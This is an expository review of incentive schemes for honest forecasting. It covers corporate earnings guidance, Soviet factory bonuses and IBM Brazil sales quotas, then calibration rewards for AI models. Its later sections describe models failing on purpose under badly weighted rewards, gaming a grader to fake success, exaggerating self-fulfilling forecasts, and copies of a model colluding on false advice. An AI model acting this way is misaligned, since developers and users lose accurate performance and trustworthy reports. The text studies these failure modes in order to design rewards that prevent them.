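If window dressing cost the manager only $5,000, it would be worth doing even in a good year, for the extra $6,250. The shareholders could prevent this by cutting the difference between the two payments after a high forecast to $100,000. But falsely forecasting a good year would then be less risky for the manager, so the shareholders would have to pay more for an honest forecast of a bad year.

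| Cost of window dressing to the manager | What shareholders do about it | Pay after a low forecast | Pay after a high forecast and high earnings | Pay after a high forecast and low earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Prevent it | $40,000 | $125,000 | $0 |
| $5,000 | Prevent it | $55,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | Tolerate it after high forecasts | $45,000 | $125,000 | $0 |

With window dressing at $5,000, tolerating it saves the shareholders $10,000 in each bad year but costs them an average of $6,250 more in each good year, because the manager collects the bonus more often. They come out ahead if more than about 38 percent of years are bad. Dutta and Gigler say shareholders may not want to prohibit earnings management, because tolerating it can make honest forecasts cheaper to obtain. They explain this tolerance without assuming, as earlier theories had, that shareholders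 can't fully commit to a contract or that managers can't tell them everything they know.

It is less clear how far the model applies to published guidance. In the model, window dressing doesn't change cash flows, so the argument for tolerating it doesn't extend to a company that cancels good research or sells goods at a discount. The model's shareholders also base part of the manager's pay on the forecast, but few companies tie pay to public guidance. Investors can punish a company for missing a high forecast, but they mark the shares down when a manager admits to a bad year, rather than offering anything like the model's flat $40,000. Some researchers have found lower abnormal accruals at companies that guide regularly, but that pattern could have other causes.

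### Forecasts that managers expect to beat

Unlike the manager in the example, who loses money by forecasting low in a good year, a manager in the stock market may gain by it. *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (Bartov, Givoly and Hayn, 2002) found that shareholders in companies that met or beat analysts' forecasts earned almost 3 percent more over the quarter than shareholders in companies that did as well but fell short of the forecasts. Investors still rewarded companies that had probably managed their earnings or the forecasts, though by less. If investors reward a company for beating a forecast even after it has talked that forecast down, managers have a reason to push analysts' expectations below their own, rather than merely into line with them.

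Dawn Matsumoto tested for this in a 2002 study. She used a company's past earnings to estimate what analysts would normally forecast, and treated an unusually low forecast as a sign that managers had guided it down. Suppose a company earned $0.90 in the same quarter last year and its recent growth suggests $0.98 this quarter. If analysts forecast $0.95 and the company reports $0.96, it has beaten the actual forecast but would have missed the expected one. Matsumoto concluded that companies used both lowered forecasts and abnormal accruals to avoid missing forecasts. Companies with many short-term institutional investors were among the most likely to meet or beat expectations. However, her method can't fully separate downward guidance from an honest response to bad news.

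Richardson and colleagues looked for a motive in executives' share sales. Many American companies let executives trade shares only in a short window after results come out, so an executive who plans to sell has a particular interest in good news that day. The researchers examined 53,653 company quarters between 1984 and 2001, along with trading by executives and directors in the 20 trading days after each set of results. When these insiders sold more shares than they bought, the company had met or beaten the analysts' final forecast 66 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent in other quarters.

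This difference could have an innocent cause, because executives may simply sell after a good quarter. Richardson and colleagues therefore looked at quarters in which analysts had started out too optimistic. The company met or beat the final forecast in 27 percent of these quarters when insiders sold afterward, and in 21 percent when they didn't. Companies whose insiders sold were also larger, more profitable and faster-growing, but the link between selling and beatable forecasts remained after the researchers controlled for such differences.

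They didn't observe what managers told analysts, and not all the evidence agrees with theirs. Other researchers compared companies that just met the forecast with companies that just missed it. They also found signs of downward guidance, but no more of it where managers later sold shares. Most of the data from 1984 to 2001 also predate October 2000, when a new rule barred American companies from giving selected analysts private guidance. Some of the downward guidance in those years may therefore have been given in private telephone calls, and would be weak evidence against public forecasts.

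Manipulating company accounts became riskier for managers after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. Following the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts and threatened them with prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Forecasts carried less legal risk because a 1995 law protected those made in good faith from lawsuits. To see how managers responded, *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2007) compared the years before and after the scandals.

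| | 1987 to mid-2001 | 2003 to mid-2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies meeting or beating the forecast that would have missed without abnormal accruals | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Share that would have missed without an unusually low forecast | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Extra share return for meeting the forecast or beating it by up to one cent | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Extra share return for beating it by more than one cent | 7.2% | 3.8% |

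Managers seem to have relied less on accruals and more on lowered forecasts. This change over time is more informative than the 47 percent, because errors in the accruals model can make an honest company that beat its forecast by a cent look as if it cheated. Lowered forecasts didn't fully replace accruals. The share of successful companies that seemed to use neither method rose from 48 to 52 percent, so some managers apparently stopped trying so hard to reach the forecast. Koh and colleagues warn that the bursting of the stock market bubble shortly before the scandals could account for some of the change.

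Large American companies still beat analysts' earnings forecasts most of the time. By 23 October 2026, about 24 percent of the S&P 500 had reported third-quarter results, and 83 percent of those companies had beaten forecasts of earnings per share, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). The average was 78 percent over five years and 77 percent over ten. If analysts forecast the middle of the likely range, companies would beat their forecasts only about half the time.

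A high beat rate doesn't show who made the forecasts too low, or whether companies adjusted their results instead. Lowered forecasts are a particularly poor explanation for the third quarter of 2026, when a record number of companies had guided above the consensus and most still beat it, though by less than usual. In early November, combined earnings were 2.7 percent above analysts' estimates, compared with a five-year average of 7.5 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

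Managers may occasionally want their company to miss analysts' forecasts. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) consider whether some guide analysts to a number that is too high for the company to meet. A company about to buy back its own shares, for instance, would pay less for them after a miss.

### What a lowered forecast costs investors

Defenders of guidance can accept much of this evidence and still prefer that companies provide it. Richardson and colleagues found that, from 1992 on, the median forecast was too high at the start of the year and about one cent too low in the final month. If guidance helped produce this pattern, it replaced a large overestimate with a small underestimate. A one-cent difference can still let a company beat a forecast it would otherwise have missed, but investors who used the final forecast had a better estimate than those who used the first.

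They can also argue that a low forecast does less damage than a distorted result. Suppose investors value the example company at 20 times its yearly earnings, so earnings of $0.96 a share make each share worth $19.20. If managers expect $0.96 but forecast $0.95, the price falls to $19.00. Someone who sells 1,000 shares in December loses $200 to the buyer, but the company loses nothing. The price recovers in February, when the company reports $0.96.

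If the company's accountants instead change an estimate and report $1.00, the shares trade at $20.00 and someone who buys 1,000 of them pays $800 too much. February's results don't correct this error because they contain it, and the buyer may not discover it until the adjustment reverses. If the company reaches $1.00 by discounting January's goods, as in the earlier example, shareholders as a group are $4 million poorer, regardless of who bought or sold shares.

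Koh and colleagues found some evidence that results became more reliable as managers used accruals less. After the scandals, meeting or beating the forecast predicted a company's cash flow over the following year better than it had before, but it predicted return on assets no better.

The comparison depends on how far managers lower the forecast. If they forecast $0.90 while expecting $0.96, the shares fall to $18.00 and the December seller loses $1,200, which is more than the buyer overpays when the accounts overstate earnings by four cents. The mistake is corrected in February, too late for someone who has already sold.

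Investors can allow for a bias they know about. If every company forecast its earnings one cent too low, they could add a cent. But if half the companies forecast one cent too low and the other half five cents too low, adding three cents to every forecast makes investors' estimates two cents too high for the first group and two cents too low for the second. Miller describes several studies in which one company's forecast moved the share prices of others in its industry, so a falsely low forecast could also cost its competitors' shareholders money.

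The December seller's loss is the buyer's gain, and managers can be among those who gain. Miller found evidence that some managers time their own share trades around forecasts, and that they may issue forecasts to get stock options on better terms. An option usually lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the day the company grants it, so a gloomy forecast just before that day benefits the executive by lowering that price.

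Miller recommends that companies make forecasting routine by adopting a written policy on when and in what form they will forecast, publishing forecasts for several periods at once, and explaining afterwards why the results differed. A fixed schedule would stop managers from choosing when to issue pessimistic forecasts. But they would still choose the number, so a manager could regularly forecast earnings a few cents too low and only have to explain why results beat the forecast.

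## The view that the right reward serves both the forecast and the result

Some economists and AI researchers think that one reward can get both honest forecasts and good results from the same agent. In their view, an agent will sometimes choose a worse result if it loses more by missing its forecast than it gains from a better result. If the penalty for missing is small enough, the agent does best by forecasting honestly and then doing as well as it can. Economists worked this out for Soviet factory managers in the 1970s, and AI researchers have since proved similar results for language models.

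### A Soviet bonus for ambitious targets

Soviet factory managers, like the managers Jensen described, understated what they could produce to get easier targets. In 1971 the government began to introduce a bonus that depended on the target as well as output, and *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analysed how it worked.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first considered abolishing targets and paying for output alone. He thought this might work where nobody had to plan around the result, but Soviet factories relied on each other for parts and materials. A shortage could be disastrous and an unexpected surplus was nearly worthless, so planners needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would make.

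Under the new system, planners gave a factory a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The manager could then choose a different target, and the planned bonus rose by β for each unit the manager added. At the end of the year, the factory received α for each unit it had produced above its chosen target, or lost γ for each unit it had fallen short. The scheme works only if α is the smallest of the three rates and γ the largest:

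0 < α < β < γ.

Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 4, and the planners offer a bonus of 100 for a tentative target of 80 units.

| Target the manager chooses | Bonus if output is 100 | Bonus if output is 110 | Bonus if output is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 110 | 120 | 160 | 170 |
| 120 | 100 | 140 | 180 |

In each column, the bonus is highest where the target equals the output, so a manager who knows what the factory will make earns the most by giving that figure as the target. The bonus also rises with output along each row, so a manager earns more by producing more, whatever the target.

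Managers don't usually know exactly what they will produce. Consider a manager who is deciding whether to raise the target by one more unit. If the factory reaches the new target, that unit earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If it falls short, the manager gains β but loses γ, a net loss of γ − β. The manager keeps raising the target until the expected gain and loss are equal. If *F* is the chance of falling short, this happens when

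(1 − *F*)(β − α) = *F*(γ − β), which gives *F* = (β − α) / (γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 4, the manager chooses a target that the factory has a one-third chance of missing. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 120 units, that target is 100, and the expected bonus is 140. A target of 105, the average output, would lower the expected bonus to 138.75.

The target is therefore a kind of honest forecast, and planners who know the rates can interpret it. Soviet rules set γ at least 30 percent above β and α at least 30 percent below it. If both differences were exactly 30 percent, managers would choose a target they had an even chance of meeting. Weitzman notes that managers who dislike risk would choose a lower one. Planners who don't know how cautious a manager is therefore can't tell exactly how likely the factory is to meet its target.

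Rearranging the formula shows why the forecast doesn't discourage output. The manager receives a fixed sum plus β for every unit produced, minus a penalty for the forecast error. The penalty is β − α for each unit above the target and γ − β for each unit below it. In the example, each unit above the target adds 2 for output and subtracts 1 for inaccuracy, so the manager still gains 1. The earlier calculation with invented numbers penalized the *square* of the miss, so each further cent above the forecast added a larger penalty than the last, and beyond some point a larger surplus lowered the reward. Under the Soviet formula, the penalty for each unit above the target is constant and always smaller than β.

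The forecast still affects behaviour, because an extra unit is worth 4 to the manager just below the target and only 1 just above it. Suppose the manager can raise output late in the year, but the effort for each extra unit feels as bad as losing 3 from the bonus. The manager will make that effort to reach the target and then stop. Weitzman shows that such a manager also chooses a higher target, because making up a shortfall feels like losing 3 per unit, while leaving it would take 4 per unit from the bonus. The chance that output would fall short without the extra effort becomes (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or one-half, so the target rises to 105 and the factory finishes at exactly 105 in half of all years.

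Weitzman counted this as an advantage, since planners could rely on the target. It is less of an advantage if the manager reaches the target by borrowing output from next year, as in Stein's model. Suppose that making one more unit now means making one and a half fewer next year, and that each of next year's units earns the manager 2. If the factory is below its target, the extra unit earns the manager 4 now and loses them 3 next year, so they gain by borrowing even though the factory loses half a unit overall. A manager already above the target may instead hold back output, because an extra unit earns only 1 this year but 2 next year if it is included in next year's target. The scheme keeps some of the distortion that made Jensen prefer straight-line pay, because the pay for each extra unit still drops at the target.

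Planners could also spoil the scheme by raising the tentative target after a good year, which would give managers a reason to avoid good years. The government meant to fix the targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this would make the problem much less acute but not end it, and he left the problem out of his calculations. Snowberger (1977), in a comment also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse it with a two-period model in which planners adjust the second target after seeing the first result. According to university lecture slides by Grigoriadis, the scheme failed in practice for this reason. Lecture slides are weak evidence, but Weitzman had little better when he wrote. He knew of sporadic reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the scheme, and he found no sign that planners had seriously analysed what the three rates should be.

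### Sales forecasts at IBM Brazil

Weitzman suggested that Western companies and governments might use similar schemes. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described one that he had designed for IBM's sales staff in Brazil. Chen (2005) explains in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* that the scheme was meant to help a company judge salespeople against the potential of their territories. Only the salespeople know that potential, and they too have reason to understate it.

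Gonik's scheme has the same structure as the Soviet one. Each salesperson submits a forecast, and pay depends on both the forecast and actual sales. Pay for a given level of sales is highest if the forecast was exactly right, and selling more always raises pay, whatever the forecast was. Gonik reported that the scheme worked, but he was judging his own design.

Chen tested Gonik's scheme in a mathematical model. A salesperson knows whether the market is good or bad, chooses how hard to work, and sells an amount that also depends on luck. The company uses the salesperson's forecast to decide how much to manufacture. Effort depends only on the middle of the three pay rates, the equivalent of β, because a salesperson who plans to sell one more unit can also forecast one more and earn the middle rate on it. In the model, though, salespeople choose their effort before luck affects their sales.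 They can't rush to close a gap at the end of the year, so the bend in pay does less harm than it might in a real sales office.

Chen compared the scheme with a menu of straight-line contracts. Suppose a company offers its salespeople a choice between $2,000 a month plus $10 per sale, and $500 a month plus $20 per sale. The two contracts pay the same at 150 sales. Someone who expects 100 sales earns $3,000 under the first contract and $2,500 under the second, while someone who expects 200 earns $4,000 under the first and $4,500 under the second. The company learns from the choice whether the salesperson expects to make more or fewer than 150 sales, and neither contract has a target at which the pay per sale changes.

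In Chen's numerical comparisons, the company made more profit with the menu than with Gonik's scheme. Chen thinks this is because salespeople work equally hard in good and bad markets under Gonik's scheme, while under the menu those in good markets choose the higher commission and work harder. Chen's model assumes particular costs and attitudes to risk, so real salespeople may respond differently, but it shows that a company can keep Jensen's straight-line pay and still get some forecast information from its staff.

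### A reward for right answers and honest probabilities

An AI model that states a probability can also be seen as choosing from a menu, where each level of confidence comes with one reward for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a menu that rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. The model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence.

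| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The researchers proved that this reward gives a model no reason to fail on purpose. If the model's chance of being right is *p* and it states *q*, it earns *p* on average for correctness. Its expected squared error, as before, is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other leaves

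*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by honestly stating *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². A better chance of success therefore always brings a higher expected reward. If the model improves its chance from 0.5 to 0.6 and states the new figure, its expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

The reward for improvement is uneven, however. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the combined reward, compared with 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. This matters when extra effort is penalized, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If a developer subtracts 0.02 from the reward for a long stretch of extra reasoning, and that reasoning would raise the chance of solving a very hard problem from 0 to 0.1, the model would gain from it under the simpler reward but lose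 under the combined one.

### When accuracy counts for too much

Developers can also change the *accuracy weight*, *k*, which is how much forecast accuracy counts relative to success. The reward is then 1 for a right answer, minus *k* times the squared error, and an honest model expects

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

A model that answers wrongly on purpose and states zero confidence gets exactly 0. It earns nothing for success, but it pays no penalty either. Deliberate failure therefore beats an honest attempt when *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) is negative. Dividing by *p* gives 1 − *k*(1 − *p*) < 0, or

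*p* < 1 − 1/*k*.

| Model's chance of success | Expected reward, *k* = 1 | Expected reward, *k* = 2 | Expected reward, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Failing pays below | never | 0.5 | 0.75 |

At a weight of 1 or less, the model earns more by making an honest attempt than by failing on purpose, as long as it has any chance of success. At a weight of 2, it earns more by failing on purpose on any question it would probably get wrong. At a weight of 4, this is true even of questions it has a 60 or 70 percent chance of getting right.

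A half-hearted attempt is never the best choice. The penalty for uncertainty, *kp*(1 − *p*), is largest at even odds and disappears when success or failure is certain. Suppose *k* is 2 and the model's best effort would give it a 0.6 chance of success. Its expected reward is then 0.12 with full effort, −0.12 with an effort that gives it a 0.3 chance, and 0 if it is certain to fail. Plotted against *p*, the expected reward is a curve that bends upward, so its highest point is always at one end of the range, either full effort or certain failure. The agent in the earlier calculation did stop after closing three-quarters of its gap, but its forecast was already fixed and each further cent cost it more than the last. The model here can restate its confidence to match whatever chance it chooses.

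A model can easily lower its chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a model that gives its best answer some of the time and gibberish the rest. If its best answers are right 80 percent of the time and half its attempts are gibberish, it is right 40 percent of the time, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0.4 on every attempt. They also point out that a model might fail on purpose only on some questions. With *k* = 2, it would have reason to answer the easier questions properly and give up on the harder ones. Its overall accuracy could still rise during training, so the developer might not notice. They saw signs of this selective failure in some of their own training runs.

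The order of events matters too. Suppose *k* is 2 and the model has to state its confidence before it starts work, much as a company gives guidance. If it honestly states 0.2, a right answer will earn it 1 − 2(0.8)² = −0.28 and a wrong answer −2(0.2)² = −0.08. From then on, it earns more by failing. The same is true after any forecast below

(*k* − 1) / (2*k*),

which is 0.25 for a weight of 2 and 0.375 for a weight of 4. These figures are half the break-even points in the table. A model with a 0.4 chance that has already stated 0.4 is better off trying to succeed, even though it would have earned more by stating zero and failing. With *k* = 1, a right answer earns more than a wrong one after any forecast above zero, so committing to a forecast early gives the model no reason to fail.

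A weight above 1 can be reasonable, because a developer may prefer a model that declines to answer when its guess would probably be false. Tan and colleagues show how to build rewards that encourage giving up below a chosen level of confidence. But if the grader marks both "I don't know" and a deliberately wrong answer as wrong, the weighted reward gives them the same score when the model reports zero confidence. The developer then has to make sure that the model gives up openly and doesn't invent an answer.

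### Why a logarithmic score breaks the guarantee

The logarithmic score, like the squared error, is a proper scoring rule. If a model states a confidence of *q*, its penalty is −ln *q* when it is right and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and states a confidence of 0.01. If it is right, the penalty is 4.61, which leaves a total of −3.61. If it is wrong, the penalty is only 0.01, which leaves −0.01, so a model that states a very low confidence gets a much higher total reward when it is wrong.

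Damani and colleagues give a general test. Let λ be the payment for a right answer, and let *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) be the penalties for stating *q* and then being right or wrong. As an honest model's chance of success *p* rises, its expected reward changes at the rate

λ − [*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0)].

The stated confidence also changes, but this doesn't affect the rate, because an honest forecast already minimizes the expected penalty and a tiny shift in it makes no first-order difference. Trying harder therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) is no greater than λ for any *p*.

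For the squared error, the difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*², or 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for a right answer is just enough to offset it. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. However large a reward the developer sets for right answers, the difference exceeds the reward when the chance of success is small enough.

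In practice the gap can be tiny if the logarithmic penalty has a small weight. With equal weight on both parts of the reward, failing on purpose earns more than trying whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65. If the penalty counts for a tenth as much, a right answer earns less than a wrong one only at stated confidences below about 0.00005. Developers can close the gap completely by limiting which confidences a model may state. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, so a weight of about 0.19 on the penalty was small enough to remove the incentive to fail on purpose.

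### Conditions for any reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. They let the payment for success vary with confidence, so a model that states *q* earns *f*(*q*) if it is right and *g*(*q*) if it is wrong. They ask for a reward under which honesty is always a best choice and a greater chance of success never lowers what an honest model expects. Assuming that *f* and *g* change smoothly, they proved that a reward does this exactly when it meets three conditions:

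- *f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) = *g*′(*q*)/*q* for every *q* between 0 and 1, where the prime marks the rate of change. If a model raises its stated confidence slightly, what it gains when right and loses when wrong must balance at honest odds. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, the extra loss has to be four times the extra gain.
- The common value of those two fractions, *h*(*q*), is never above zero. Stating more confidence then never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
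- *f*(0⁺) ≥ *g*(0⁺), where 0⁺ means a confidence just above zero. Even a model that claims almost no chance of success must earn at least as much for a right answer as for a wrong one.

If *h*(*q*) is below zero everywhere, honesty is the only best choice and any improvement in the chance of success raises the expected reward. A reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong also passes the test, but only weakly, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

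The last condition rules out deliberate failure. An honest model's expected reward rises with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. This difference never falls as confidence grows, so if it isn't negative at zero confidence, it isn't negative anywhere. For a squared error with weight *k*, the rewards at zero confidence are 1 − *k* for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so *k* can again be at most 1.

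Adam Kalai and colleagues devised a quiz that helps explain why such rewards work. A right answer earns 1 point, a skipped question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. Suppose the model has to state its confidence before it learns *t*, and a program submits its answer only if that confidence is at least *t*. If the model overstates its confidence, the program will submit some answers that lose points on average, and if it understates its confidence, it will miss chances to gain points. The model also can't gain by failing on purpose, because a submitted answer earns more if it is right and a withheld answer earns 0 either way.

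Tan and colleagues proved that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted combination of such quizzes with different thresholds *t*, plus a fixed amount that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Damani and colleagues used a reward that weights each quiz by 2(1 − *t*).

Giving every threshold the same weight produces a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. This reward meets all the conditions, even though it includes a logarithm and puts no limit on the penalty for a confident wrong answer. The plain logarithmic score does not meet them because it puts no limit on the penalty for a *right* answer given with low confidence.

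Developers can also choose whether to punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right. Under the reward with equal weights, stating 0.9 lowers its expected reward by about 0.13, and stating 0.5 lowers it by about 0.05. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, either mistake lowers it by 0.04.

### What the guarantee assumes

These proofs cover a model that gives one answer, which a grader marks as entirely right or entirely wrong. Many tasks call for several answers or can be partly completed. For example, a doctor may want several possible diagnoses, and a program may pass seven of its ten tests.

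*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.3 each. The model earns a point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of its confidences. With three answers, averaging gives each one an accuracy weight of 1/3, well inside the safe range. This reward doesn't deal with partial credit, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work. Weitzman's scheme handles a result that can be any number, such as a factory's output or a company's profit. But it elicits only one point in the range of likely results, and the rate at which pay rises with the result changes at that point.

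The grader's errors also affect the forecast. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers, a model that is right 80 percent of the time will pass only 72 percent of the time. Its best forecast is then 72 percent, which understates how often it is right.

A more serious problem arises if the model can influence the grader. In the proofs, *p* is the chance that the grader marks the answer right, whether because the answer is better or because a trick succeeded. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem and finds a way to make the grader accept anything. Under a reward for correctness alone, the trick raises the model's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. Under the combined reward, the trick raises it from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The difference, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty for uncertainty that the model now avoids. So a reward that removes the motive to fail on purpose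 can strengthen the motive to fake success. Similarly, a manager about to miss a forecast can inflate profit both to improve the reported result and to meet the forecast.

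## The view that the forecaster should be kept apart from the outcome

Other researchers think forecasters should not be scored on events they can influence. A forecaster can change an event even if it does nothing but forecast, because people read the forecast and react to it. These researchers want to stop rewarding the forecaster for that influence, or to have one person or system do the task and another forecast the result.

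### When the forecast changes the event

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines a proposal to make powerful AI safer by building systems that make predictions but never act. One of its examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If readers see a high probability, more withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

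Suppose the chance of a run is 52.5 percent if the AI forecasts zero, and rises by 2.5 points for every 10 points the AI adds to its forecast. If it forecasts 70 percent, the true chance is 70 percent. This is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, meaning one that matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome after accounting for the forecast's own effect. It is the only honest forecast the AI can give here, but it doesn't get the best Brier score.

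| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.5% | 0.225 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.210 |
| 100% | 77.5% | 0.225 |

The AI scores best by forecasting 80 percent. That forecast overstates the chance of a run by 7.5 percentage points and makes a run 2.5 percentage points more likely than the honest forecast would.

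If the AI raises its forecast from 70 to 71 percent, the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance adds only about 0.00006 to its expected score. But the run's outcome also becomes slightly more certain, which lowers the score's penalty for uncertainty by about 0.001. A small enough exaggeration therefore always improves the score, unless the forecast has no effect or the true chance is exactly 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions and leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling.

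They also work out how inaccurate it can be. Suppose each point added to a forecast *q* moves the true chance by at most *L* points. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast then misses the true chance by at most

*L* × |*q* − ½|.

In the bank example *L* is 0.25, so the limit at a forecast of 80 percent is 7.5 points, which equals the error. A forecast can be at most 50 points from even odds, so at this *L* the error could never exceed 12.5 points. In their simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors reached the limit whenever *L* was 0.5 or less.

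When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by penalizing mistakes very unevenly. To keep the error in the bank example within one point, the exponential rule that the researchers use in their proof would have to penalize a small mistake about 1,800 times as heavily when the true chance is 80 percent as when it is 50 percent. They prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

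Honesty would not solve the whole problem either. In the paper's version of the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-fulfilling. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so a forecaster choosing between those two would have no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank more likely to survive.

Developers can instead train the forecaster without giving it credit for changing the event. After each forecast, the training process treats the resulting chance as fixed and moves the next forecast toward it. In the first bank example, a forecast of 60 percent would lead to 67.5 percent, then 69.4, then 69.8, and so on toward 70. The AI never gains by making a run more likely. But its forecasts still affect depositors, and if several forecasts are self-fulfilling, the one the AI reaches may depend on where it starts.

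This analysis covers influence through the forecast alone, and not the more direct influence that comes from running the company or doing the task.

### Advisers who steer decisions

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) studies forecasters who advise someone else on what to do. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No single forecast can be honest for these patients, because any forecast above 70 percent brings extra care, which cuts the risk to 20 percent, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90 percent.

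The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent. With that forecast, the patient gets no extra care, the true risk is 90 percent, and the expected Brier score is 0.13. A forecast of 71 percent would save most of these patients but have a worse expected score, 0.42.

The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower risk. But it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. An honest adviser reports a risk of 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without. The hospital gives the care, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the adviser falsely claims that the risk with care is 95 percent, the hospital withholds it. The hospital then scores the adviser only on the accurate forecast of 90 percent, which gives a better expected score of 0.09.

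In the same way, a finance chief judged only on accuracy might talk a company out of a promising project because its returns are hard to predict. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single adviser's forecasts lead to the right choice. A rule that rewarded the adviser for good outcomes could avoid this, but someone would first have to specify how good each outcome is. The decision-maker could also choose at random some of the time, but in medical care that would mean sometimes withholding treatment that works.

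Hudson proposes hiring at least two advisers and scoring them against each other. With two advisers, each adviser's score is the other's Brier score minus their own, so the scores always add up to zero. For each option, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast.

If both advisers are honest, both score zero whatever the hospital does, so neither gains from a more predictable patient. Suppose instead that the first claims the risk is 95 percent if the patient gets care, while the second honestly reports 20 percent. The hospital believes the second adviser and gives the care. The first adviser's expected Brier score is 0.72 and the second's is 0.16, so the first loses about 0.56 and the second gains the same amount.

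An adviser could also try to make the wrong option look good, for instance by claiming that the risk without care is only 10 percent. The hospital would then withhold care and check that false forecast against the outcome, so the adviser would lose 0.64 to an honest rival. If both advisers make the same false claim about care, both score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. So no shared lie that leads to the wrong choice is stable. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind work, so developers are unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

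The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. If the advisers make different errors, a hospital that believes the more favourable forecast will tend to believe the one with the more optimistic error. Hudson expects small errors to do little harm, and shows that with two advisers the hospital could average their forecasts instead. The advisers also have little reason to be precise about options the hospital won't choose.

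Collusion is a further risk. The advisers' combined score is always zero, so they can't raise it by colluding. But they also lose nothing by telling the same lie, so the hospital is protected only if one of them is willing to abandon it. Advisers who care about something besides their scores might not be willing. Two copies of one AI model might give the same false forecast without communicating. Hudson discusses coalitions only as a way to support honesty. With three or more advisers and averaged forecasts, one honest adviser may be unable to change the decision, but several working together could.

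In a simulated test with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models so that they could gain by steering the decision. Models scored individually became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Some of these models competed against copies of themselves, but Hudson treated the copy's forecast as fixed during training, so the experiment couldn't test whether more capable copies would collude.

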